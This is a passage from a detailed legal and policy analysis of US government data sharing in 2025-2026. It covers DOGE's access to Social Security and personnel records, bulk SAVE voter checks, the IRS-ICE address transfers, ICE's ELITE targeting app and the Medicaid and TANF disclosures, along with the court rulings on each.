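The strongest safeguard is that an agency may not cut or stop a person's benefits because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. The board can waive full verification for some simple kinds of data if it has high confidence in their accuracy, but the person still receives notice. A rule like this would have prevented Britain's HMRC from suspending Child Benefit because of airline data at the start of each enquiry.

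The law applies only to matches that concern federal benefits, debts arising from them, or federal personnel and payroll records, so it does not cover a comparison of health records with a list of people to deport. It also exempts many tax matches, matches for statistical research or counter-intelligence, and matches by law enforcement agencies that are already investigating a named person. Congress has since exempted inspectors general when they look for fraud. The law therefore protects a benefit claimant against a wrong match better than it protects someone the government wants to arrest.

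### Why lawsuits over disclosure often fail

People can claim damages for an unlawful disclosure only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and the disclosure harmed them. The Act entitles successful plaintiffs to at least $1,000, but in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) the Supreme Court limited this minimum to people who prove actual damages.

In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act cover only financial loss. The Department of Transportation had given the Social Security Administration a list of about 45,000 pilots, which the agency compared with its benefit records. The comparison exposed Stanmore Cooper, who had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities but had disclosed it to claim disability benefits. Cooper lost his licence, pleaded guilty to a false statement and later sued over the sharing of his medical information. A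 district court found that the government had violated the Act, but Cooper could not recover damages because he had claimed only for humiliation and distress.

Most people whose files an agency shares have no financial loss to prove, and they may not know about the disclosure. Officials who wilfully break the rules commit a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them.

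The Act lets courts order an agency to correct a file or show it to the person concerned, but has no similar provision for stopping a disclosure. Plaintiffs who want an injunction therefore usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside unlawful agency action. Under either statute, they need standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury.

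### The 2025 order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which treats barriers between agencies' records as a cause of waste. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to help agencies share and consolidate them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that the federal government must have "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if a private company stores it. The order directs agencies to act only as the law allows, so it left the Privacy Act in force. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a House bill from December 2025, would write the order into statute.

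The administration argues that agencies cannot detect fraud and overpayments if they cannot see each other's files, and that separate systems make them duplicate work. An opinion article, Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025), calls data silos a long-standing obstacle to accountability. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud.

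POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, replies that the order has little to do with efficiency. It argues that pooling the data goes against good security practice and helps the administration deport people while weakening privacy.

Fighting fraud justifies a lot of data matching, but the 1988 law already allows this if agencies estimate the savings and check the results. A government could reasonably ask Congress to make matching agreements quicker. Fraud is a weaker reason to give officials open access before they have decided how to use the data. The administration also wanted data for purposes other than fighting fraud. Five days after the order on silos, Trump signed another directing the Social Security Administration to make its databases available for checking voters' citizenship.

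### DOGE and the Social Security records

The Social Security Administration holds bank details, medical histories and tax information on nearly everyone in the country. The Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to modernise government technology, arrived at the agency in early 2025 and demanded access to records that identified people by name. Career officials resigned after a standoff, and a new acting head of the agency gave DOGE access. Three organisations representing seven million people sued.

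A judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to Social Security Administration (SSA) data. In April 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, kept the restrictions in place. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) quotes Judge Robert King's finding that DOGE had wider access than "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees" and did not need it. The Supreme Court suspended the restrictions that summer.

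Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) describes a January 2026 court filing in which the government had to correct its account and admit that DOGE staff had used an unauthorised server. Two of them had also gained access to sensitive data after a judge had forbidden it, and one had signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency still did not know everything DOGE had seen and shared.

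On 10 April 2026 the Fourth Circuit nevertheless set aside the Maryland judge's order. Judging the case on the evidence from 2025, it found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm. King, dissenting in part, objected that the government had given the lower court "patently false information" and that the judges should have considered the corrected record. The objection is strong because the majority's approach let the government benefit from failing to disclose facts in time. However, the majority left the lower court free to consider the new evidence. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the Maryland judge has since refused to withdraw an order that lets the plaintiffs seek evidence on whether DOGE defied the earlier restrictions.

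The same ruling made it easier to bring such cases by rejecting the government's argument that nobody is injured when one government employee reads a file that another may lawfully read. Judge Toby Heytens gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, which injures the patient even if the janitor never tells anyone. On the plaintiffs' theory, he wrote, "DOGE is the nosy janitor". The court compared the harm to intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established ground for suing someone who pries into private affairs. It also rejected the reasoning of an earlier panel, which had doubted that plaintiffs had standing to challenge DOGE's access at other agencies.

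### The ruling on personnel files

DOGE also gained access to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds files on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. Unions sued in February 2025 and won a preliminary injunction that June. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act by unlawfully disclosing records and failing to keep them secure, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

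The Privacy Act's exception for need within the agency covers employees only if they need the records for their jobs. The government argued that the people who received access were OPM employees, but Cote found that the DOGE staff had no job-related need for the data. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a statement from a group representing the plaintiffs, quotes Cote as saying that modernising computers "does not necessarily require access to confidential" personal information.

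This reading of the Act matters because it prevents an administration from opening every database by putting its own people on each agency's payroll. But the ruling came about 20 months after the unions sued. By July 2026 the government could say that no DOGE agent still had access, that OPM had found no sign that anyone had extracted the data, and that the court therefore had nothing left to order. Cote has not yet decided on relief. A separate proposed class action over federal employees' data is proceeding in Washington, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

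### Social Security data and the voter rolls

The most consequential ruling concerns SAVE, a DHS system that Congress created in 1986 to check whether foreigners qualify for public benefits. For decades officials looked up one person at a time in immigration records. In 2025 DHS connected the system to Social Security data and opened it to bulk searches, so states could check their entire voter rolls.

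The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how the new exchange works. A state uploads voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records and reports whether each person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. DHS then passes the relevant results to the state. If the state entered only a partial number and the search found a match, DHS receives the voter's full number for its own records.

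By April 2026 states had run more than 60 million voters through the system, which marked 21,000 as potential noncitizens. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes one mistake. Anthony Nel, born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas flagged him as a possible noncitizen, and he lost his registration because he did not answer a letter in time. He regained his registration after showing election officials his passport. The 1988 duty to verify a match first would not have helped him, because it protects benefits, not voter registration.

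DHS and the Social Security Administration published their Privacy Act notices only after the League of Women Voters and others had sued over changes that were already in effect. The notices drew tens of thousands of negative comments, but the agencies did not change their plans. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expanded system violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments on the Social Security Act only after it lost.

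On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the system to run again during the appeal (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The Court accepted that the plaintiffs probably had standing, since an error in one member's records would probably have forced her to prove her citizenship again. But it thought they would probably lose because a 1996 immigration law says that, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no agency or official may restrict the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS. The majority concluded that Congress must have meant to authorise such exchanges and that the 1996 law probably overrides the Privacy Act's limits on them.

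Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials who obstruct information exchange but does not repeal other statutes that forbid disclosure. The majority called this distinction illusory, because an official who withholds data under the Privacy Act is still restricting the exchange. The majority's reading gives full effect to the words "any other provision", but it also makes a rule against obstruction an exception to the country's main privacy law. The order is provisional and covers only information about citizenship or immigration status, but immigration enforcement is where the government most wants other agencies' data.

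The Privacy Act still has some force in a related dispute. The Justice Department demanded complete voter lists from all the states, including details that states usually withhold, and sued those that refused. On 9 October, Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set this policy aside, partly on Privacy Act grounds. In *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), dated 2 November, the judge refused to suspend that decision while the government appeals.

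### Routine use and the German change of purpose

Both countries allow the state to reuse data for a new purpose, but they ask different questions before it may do so.

| Point | US routine use | German change of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the permission | The agency, by publishing a notice | Parliament, by passing a specific statute |
| Test | The new purpose must be compatible with the original one | The new purpose must justify the interference; for covertly gathered data, it must be as weighty as a new collection would require |
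| Facts needed in the individual case | None under the Act | For police data, generally specific grounds for further investigation |
| People protected | Citizens and permanent residents, with few exceptions | Everyone |
| Main way to challenge it | A lawsuit against the agency, with damages only for financial loss | A complaint to the Constitutional Court, which can strike down the statute |

On paper, the American compatibility test can protect routine files better than Germany's hypothetical re-collection test, which does little for them, because it depends on how closely the new use is related to the purpose of collection. Anna told an officer about a burglary so that the police could find the burglar. Checking her housing benefit is a different purpose, however harmless the original conversation was, so a court that applied the *Britt* standard strictly could protect her statement.

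Who decides on a new use of data matters more than this advantage. An American agency can announce the use in a notice, dismiss the objections and begin a month later, whereas a German authority has to wait for parliament. Congress can also override the Privacy Act with a much vaguer law than German constitutional law would accept. The 1996 law does not mention Social Security records or voter rolls, and Congress could not have had SAVE's bulk searches in mind when it passed the law. American law is more precise about tax returns, which have their own detailed confidentiality statute.

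## US tax records and immigration enforcement

American law protects tax records much more strictly than the Privacy Act protects most other government files. Section 6103 of the tax code makes them confidential and lists the exceptions in detail, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot create a new one by publishing a notice. Congress rewrote the section in 1976, two years after it passed the Privacy Act. Both laws were responses to Watergate. In 2025 the Trump administration relied on one of the exceptions to obtain addresses for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The government's lawyer acknowledged in court that sharing on this scale was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026).

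The IRS has these addresses because everyone who earns income in the United States must report it, whatever their immigration status. People who cannot get a Social Security number file under a taxpayer number issued by the IRS. When the IRS proposed these numbers in 1995, it said that having one would create no inference about a person's immigration status and that section 6103 strictly prohibited giving the information to other agencies. Much like President Taft's census proclamation, this assurance offered confidentiality in return for information. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Judge Talwani (2026) found that millions of noncitizens rely on the assurance when they file, and that they pay tens of billions of dollars in taxes.

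### What section 6103 protects

No federal officer or employee may disclose a tax return or "return information" unless the tax code allows it. Return information covers nearly everything the IRS holds about a taxpayer, including the person's name, mailing address and taxpayer number. The rule also binds officials at other agencies who receive the data. They must store it securely, limit who can see it, keep a record of any disclosure, and return it or make it unreadable after use.

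Three of the exceptions concern people who investigate crimes unrelated to tax:

- For information the taxpayer supplied, such as the income on a return, investigators need a court order. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime, that the information may be relevant, and that the investigators cannot reasonably get it elsewhere.
- To locate a fugitive, they need a court order and an existing federal arrest warrant for a felony.
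- For information from other sources, such as documents that police seized and sent to the IRS, section 6103(i)(2) requires only a written request.

According to the IRS's internal manual, Congress did not want investigators to get information more easily from the IRS than by compelling the taxpayer to produce it. This reasoning resembles Germany's hypothetical re-collection test, but Congress applied it to routine files, which the German test barely protects.

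### How a written request should work

Only the head of a federal agency, its inspector general or certain Justice Department officials may make a request under section 6103(i)(2). The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which the agency is investigating, and the specific reason the information may be relevant. The IRS may give the information only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal matter, and they may use it only for that matter.

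An agency requesting tax records must supply the person's address, even when an address is what it wants. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that this requirement limits access to records of people the government has already specifically identified. The IRS also used to refuse any request that sought only an address.

Suppose Anna Weber and her brother live in the United States, and an investigator is preparing to charge him with wilfully ignoring a deportation order. The investigator's agency sends the IRS the brother's name, an old address, the case and the reason for asking. An IRS employee checks the request and replies with the address on his latest tax return, which is Anna's flat. A proper request can therefore lead officers to Anna's home, but only after the agency has justified it and an IRS employee has reviewed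 it.

### The agreement and the resignations

In February 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help locate about 700,000 people with final deportation orders. Some IRS employees left during the negotiations, according to Talwani's opinion. The Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement on 7 April. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal, Hussein (2026) reported in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’* Ten days after the signing, the IRS deleted its manual's rule against address-only requests.

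On paper, the agreement followed the statute. ICE promised to supply the required details for each person, including the date of the deportation order and the officers working on the criminal case. The IRS promised to review each request and return any invalid ones. The main offence was wilfully failing to leave the country within 90 days of a final deportation order. ICE needed a crime of this kind because section 6103(i)(2) does not cover civil deportation, which was the administration's main aim.

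On 5 June ICE asked for data on 7,615,279 people, whom it called "the full alien population". It gave no tax periods, lacked addresses for some of them, and said it wanted to "enrich the data". The IRS refused two days later. ICE tried again on 24 June with about 7.3 million records. IRS staff found that this request lacked a letter from the head of the agency, specific reasons, the names of the investigators, and a promise to use the addresses only for criminal matters.

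These refusals are the best evidence that the statute worked inside the IRS. Even after their acting head had resigned over the deal, staff checked ICE's requests against the statute's conditions and rejected requests covering millions of people. But three days after its second request, ICE sent a third, covering about 1.28 million people, and the IRS decided that it substantially complied.

### How the IRS matched 1.28 million people

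The IRS wrote a script to process the file. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, and the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describe how it worked:

1. The script rejected entries with an empty address field. It accepted any other entry in which it found a number of five or nine digits, which it took for a ZIP code.
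2. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the script compared the number and the person's name with IRS records. It did not compare the addresses.
3. If there was no number, both the name and the address had to match exactly.
4. When it found a match, the IRS gave ICE the last address it had for that person.

The IRS also kept only people who had overstayed a deportation order by more than 90 days. On 7 August 2025 it told ICE that it had provided 47,289 addresses, a match rate of about 3.7 percent. It had matched 42,695 of them (90.3 percent) by taxpayer number and the other 4,594 by name and address. TIGTA later calculated that the 47,289 records belonged to about 46,965 people.

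The IRS may have had data on some of the other 96 percent despite the low match rate. Some people were not matched because they had not overstayed for long enough, and others may never have filed a return. The script also missed people because of trivial differences, such as "AVE" versus "AVE." or "John Michael Doe" versus "JohnMichael Doe". TIGTA did not count these failures, so its report does not show how many people they kept off the list.

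Yet the same script accepted entries that contained no address, including one that consisted of "failed to provide" and an impossible ZIP code. It could also treat a five-digit house number as a ZIP code. If ICE had written "refused to provide U.S. address" for Anna's brother but had his taxpayer number, the IRS could still have sent ICE the address of Anna's flat.

This was ordinary data matching and needed no advanced AI. The script compared names and numbers and looked for digits. Agencies were already comparing benefit and payroll files in bulk by the 1980s. Software that could handle misspellings and abbreviations would probably have found more people, but it would not have made the requests any more lawful.

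### What the IRS admitted in February 2026

TIGTA raised the faulty addresses with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS then checked the records by hand, confirmed the problem and told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on 23 January 2026. On 11 February the IRS's chief risk officer, Dottie Romo, disclosed the problem in court, estimating that ICE had supplied an incomplete or insufficient address for less than 5 percent of the 47,289 people, or fewer than 2,400.

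Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing one of the lawsuits in Washington, counted about 42,695 violations. The figures differ because the IRS counted only visibly defective addresses, whereas the judge counted every match by taxpayer number, since the IRS had never checked whether the address ICE supplied was the taxpayer's. Her count fits the statute better, because the statute requires the "address of the taxpayer", and a complete address that belongs to someone else does not meet that requirement.

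Most of these matches probably identified the right person, since both the name and the number had to agree. That makes the case a useful test of a firewall, because section 6103 forbids the disclosure even when the data is accurate.

### Why one court upheld the agreement and blocked the procedure

Immigrant groups had sued in March 2025, before the IRS and ICE signed their agreement. Their case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, challenged the agreement itself, and on 24 February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block it. Judge Edwards (2026) explained that section 6103(i)(2) excludes information supplied by the taxpayer, but does not count the taxpayer's identity as such information. The tax code defines identity to include the mailing address. The IRS may therefore disclose an address alone, without a court order, if it receives a valid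 request.

The plaintiffs argued that Congress added the clause for a narrower purpose, to let the IRS tell investigators whose bank records or seized documents it was sending them. A 1982 congressional report and a White House memo from that year, which Talwani quotes, support this reading. The plaintiffs also asked why Congress would require a judge's approval to find a fugitive if an agency could get the same address by letter. These are good arguments about what Congress wanted, but the court found the text clear. It also pointed to a 1981 Senate report that described section 6103(i)(2) as a way to get current addresses.

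Edwards expressly left open whether the IRS had followed the agreement. The government had told the court that the IRS would not respond to a request without the taxpayer's name and address, but had to correct this statement after Romo's disclosure. Edwards wrote that the agency had to know that the address was the taxpayer's and that "not any random address will suffice".

The other Washington case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, challenged what the IRS had actually done. In November 2025 Kollar-Kotelly barred the IRS from giving DHS, which includes ICE, any more data under section 6103(i)(2) without strictly complying with that provision. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order on 8 September 2026. It found that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, because it did not require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address and did not limit disclosure to people working personally and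 directly on the criminal case.

The procedure's departure from the agreement also countered the government's claim that there was no final decision for a court to review. In *Centro*, the court had treated the agreement as a policy statement without legal effect. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the *Centro* opinion, said at a hearing in May that Romo had "essentially described" the data exchange programme. On this view, the IRS could not dismiss the faulty disclosures as isolated mistakes, because they were how the programme worked.

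FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's reply to the complaint that the order hindered law enforcement: "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court." The order still allows lawful disclosures, but the IRS must notify the lower court in advance, under seal if necessary to protect an investigation. The judges also warned that officials who wilfully and illegally disclose tax data face civil and criminal penalties.

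The two rulings are consistent, but they expose a weakness in this kind of protection. An agency can sign an agreement that repeats the statute, survive a court challenge to the agreement's text, and then break the rules in practice. By contrast, the German court in the Hessian police case judged the law by everything it permitted. The American plaintiffs needed evidence of how the IRS handled the requests, and ICE already had the addresses by the time they obtained that evidence.

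### The order against using the addresses

Kollar-Kotelly's order came three and a half months after the transfer and stopped further disclosures by the IRS. ICE was not a defendant in that case, but it was in a separate lawsuit that four community organisations had filed in Massachusetts in September 2025. They asked the federal court there to stop ICE from using the data it already held. On 5 February 2026, Talwani barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying, sharing or acting on the data.

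By then, a technical unit at ICE had compared the addresses with its own list and found that about 33,000, roughly 70 percent of those it had received, were new. It made the data available to a second unit that analyses law enforcement systems. ICE told the court that the data was still on the government computer of its "lead architect", that only this person had access, and that ICE had not yet added the data to its main databases. ICE did not say whether the lead architect was an employee or a contractor.

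ICE had named one recipient for the whole file, an assistant director in its enforcement division. The government argued that this official was personally engaged in overseeing and managing the enforcement work. Talwani rejected this argument because overseeing other people's investigations is not the same as working on them. Nobody could work directly on more than a million cases, and the request did not name the officers who might have handled individual cases.

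Judge Talwani was also troubled that ICE officers gather evidence about a person before deciding whether to recommend prosecution or begin civil deportation. She could not see how an officer would use an address for one purpose and ignore it for the other. This is a difficult problem for any firewall that applies only when officers act on data, because an officer who has read an address cannot unlearn it. She also found nothing to suggest that ICE was conducting specific criminal investigations of the people on its list.

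The government appealed, saying in its June brief that the order was hindering criminal enforcement, according to TaxProf Blog's *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE* (2026). In August it argued that the organisations' injuries were too speculative for them to sue. The First Circuit, the regional appeals court, heard the case on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

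### Security problems at ICE

The protection Section 6103 provides also depends on how well the receiving agency secures the data. The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards in November 2023 because ICE was already getting some tax information through the Justice Department under the stricter court-order route. TIGTA found that security problems from that review were still unresolved when the IRS sent the addresses. ICE had missed three deadlines for reporting how it would fix them, and the plan it submitted in July 2025 had no completion dates.

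In that plan, ICE said it advised its staff not to receive tax data directly. They were supposed to view it at a federal prosecutor's office or invite an IRS criminal investigator to join the case. A few weeks later, ICE received more than 47,000 addresses directly.

ICE had not sent its next update by May 2026, and a partial government shutdown had delayed the IRS's inspection. TIGTA made no recommendations, partly because the IRS said it had shared nothing more under the agreement. TIGTA's report is strong evidence about the script and the safeguards, but it did not examine whether the agreement was legal, so the legal conclusions come from the courts.

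### A rule for single requests and a file of 1.28 million

Section 6103(i)(2) assumes an investigator with a suspect. The table compares its conditions with what the courts and TIGTA found in the bulk transfer.

| Condition | Bulk transfer in summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer's address | Any entry with a five- or nine-digit number could pass |
| The tax period | Missing from the request, according to Kollar-Kotelly |
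| A specific reason | No individual reasons |
| A recipient working personally and directly on the case | One named official for the whole file, with two other units handling the data |
| Use solely for the criminal matter | The officers who might use the data also handle civil deportations |

Even at five minutes each, properly checking 1.28 million requests would have taken one IRS employee more than 50 working years. Because of the volume, the IRS used a script, which replaced a judgement about whether ICE had identified the right taxpayer with a search for digits.

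A better script could have caught the missing addresses, and ICE could have used software to fill in a tax period and a plausible reason for everyone on the list. The condition on recipients is harder to automate because it requires a person who is actually working on the case. As long as courts enforce this condition, the number of investigators limits how many addresses ICE can lawfully receive. This makes the condition the provision's most valuable protection against bulk matching, although Congress wrote it long before anyone proposed a transfer of this size.

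The court orders also stopped a programme that was meant to continue, since the IRS had committed to sending ICE more data on a monthly or regular basis. The orders do not make the protection permanent, because Congress could amend section 6103. The government may also try to rely on the Supreme Court's September 2026 order on voter checks, although the 1996 law behind that order does not obviously cover addresses.

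DHS and ICE have also sought to acquire taxpayer numbers from private providers through procurement contracts, according to Politico reporting cited in TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026). Critics call this a way around the court orders. Section 6103 restricts what the IRS may disclose, but it does not stop a company from selling similar information obtained elsewhere.

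## Benefit records, bought data and the ICE targeting app

A court order bars ICE from using the addresses in IRS tax records, but the government has other ways to find out where someone lives. Health and welfare agencies hold addresses under laws that have proved weaker than section 6103, and private companies sell many more. ICE officers can look up addresses from many such sources on their phones in ELITE, an app that Palantir built for them.

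### What an officer sees

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is an ICE app that fills a map with potential deportation targets. An officer can open a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described the app in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony.

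404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that the score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is. The sources include the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications, and "CLEAR", which is also the name of a Thomson Reuters product for searching personal records.

Suppose Anna Weber's brother gave her flat as his address at an American hospital last month. The address would presumably score well because it is recent and comes from an official source. But the score rates only the address, not whether the law allows his deportation or who else lives in the flat.

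Anna could also appear on ELITE's map. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony from a lawsuit over arrests in late 2025. An officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and could apply to people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens.

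### What the AI does

DHS's official account of ELITE is *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI systems. The entry lists 7 June 2025 as the date operations began. ELITE uses commercially available language models to find addresses in warrants and rap sheets (criminal history records), which officers find slow to read by hand. The providers trained the models on public data, but ELITE uses them to process live ICE records. Officers receive "enriched leads", decide which are worth pursuing and share those with other offices.

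The entry does not mention AI choosing whom to arrest. It also does not specify whether AI is used for the map or the confidence score, and a simple formula could calculate the score from an address's source and age. Much of ELITE's power comes from joining records, which agencies could do long before language models existed. The models add addresses that were previously hard to find in free text.

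White House rules require risk management for "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes this as AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. DHS first presumed ELITE was high-impact but then decided it was not, reasoning that the AI only extracts and standardises addresses and that officers check the results before they act. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, thinks the inventory significantly understates ELITE's scope and power.

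DHS's reasoning is defensible for the language models alone, but it relies on officers' checks, and the Oregon evidence casts doubt on those. Officers in Woodburn saw a man get into a van, ran its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The judge also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". A wrong address can do harm before anyone reviews an arrest, because it can lead officers to watch the wrong home. The rules let an agency assess the AI component separately from the targeting tool it feeds.

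### The missing privacy assessment

The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires a federal agency to write a privacy impact assessment for a new system, explaining what personal data the system uses, why, who receives it and how the agency protects it. The public can then learn which records the system uses before officers depend on it, although an assessment does not block the system. DHS published an assessment for Palantir's older case management system at ICE. It never published one for ELITE, according to Loftus's report for The Intercept, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026). Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse.

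ICE gave the ELITE app to thousands of people. It hired more than 12,000 employees in a rushed campaign, and many started work before their background checks were finished. One of the new deportation officers said that ELITE was among the first applications recruits received and that they could open it without full clearance. Five ICE officials from different regions told Loftus that the app comes installed on every deportation officer's phone, and that colleagues whose checks were unfinished were still working in their areas. DHS and Palantir did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

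These are mostly insiders' accounts, but accounts from different regions agree, which suggests a general practice. This practice is the opposite of the restricted access that the German court suggested in the Hessian case.

The contract and the data transfers behind ELITE are also unclear. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, could not establish whether the app is part of ImmigrationOS, a larger Palantir system that ICE bought without competitive bidding. ICE justified that purchase by saying that it was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues object that, by this reasoning, an agency's dependence on a supplier could justify every later purchase from it. They also found no public matching agreement between HHS and ICE, though the 1988 matching law probably does not require one for deportation.

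### Medicaid addresses

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it and must send extensive data on their members to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency within HHS. The data includes names, addresses, Social Security numbers, immigration status and health information, which the states say is supposed to stay confidential. GBH (2025) reported that in June 2025 senior HHS officials had CMS share data with DHS on millions of people from California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, DC. All four let some immigrants who do not qualify for Medicaid, including some without legal status, use state-funded health programmes.

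A group of states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked HHS from sharing the data with ICE. The government relied on an immigration statute that requires federal agencies to tell the immigration authorities, on request, who and where noncitizens are. In late December Chhabria largely accepted that argument for simple facts. From early January, HHS could again share "basic biographical, location and contact information" about immigrants living in the country illegally, according to Newsday. Under that ruling, ICE could get the brother's address, but CMS could not share Anna's data if she was a citizen.

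CMS broke this rule almost immediately. On 7 January it sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another dataset it sent that month, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Chhabria warned officials in April that they could not use the data if they could not be careful with it, and that in late May he paused the sharing for immigration enforcement.

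In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the large file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE section chief, Alberto Briseno, knew of no others but said it was technically difficult to be sure that ICE had found every version.

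ICE had also passed the January dataset to Palantir. When the states asked how officials had made sure contractors deleted it, the government answered that someone had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was now gone from the chat. A redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file, but Palantir did not immediately tell Joffe-Block whether it had done so.

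The EFF, a digital rights group, connects the HHS addresses in ELITE with Medicaid. The July filings make that connection more plausible because Palantir, which built the app, received Medicaid data, but they do not prove that Palantir loaded that data into ELITE. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, had sued in April because HHS and CMS had not produced records about the data sharing (National Health Law Program, 2026).

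The government has since asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on potentially all noncitizens without permanent status. In September he ordered the 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. He was unsure how the injunction should treat people who came to the United States as children and have temporary protection from deportation. His rule requires CMS to sort millions of people by legal status before it sends anything. A complete ban on transfers would be much easier to follow and check.

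### Records of families on cash aid

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) gives cash and other help to poor families through the states. On 23 June 2026, HHS announced it would expand its federal file on recipients and create a new "routine use", which an agency can use to authorize its own disclosures. The records may include Social Security numbers, addresses and detailed immigration status, according to EPIC's *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a complaint by three nonprofit groups.

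HHS says it needs the data to check whether states follow the programme's rules. NCLEJ's *Privacy Groups Sue HHS Over Expanded Access to Sensitive TANF Records* notes that the plan names DHS and the Social Security Administration as possible sources for verifying records. To verify someone with DHS, HHS would normally have to send DHS that person's details, so a compliance check could also give immigration authorities the person's address.

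A group of states sued on the same day as the nonprofits, 3 August. In their complaint, published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2026), the states argue that the notice would let HHS give the records to any public or private body it chose. In the nonprofits' case in Brooklyn, the government's lawyers cited a law that allows federal agencies to conduct "additional audits" necessary for their responsibilities. Judge Eric Komitee asked them to specify which responsibilities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Make the Road States v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

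On 3 September he refused to block the plan because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, as Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports. Irreparable harm is harm that a court could not remedy later. The states lost their request for an injunction in Washington on 28 September, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *TANF Data Sharing Threat* (2026). Neither ruling is a final decision on whether the plan is lawful.

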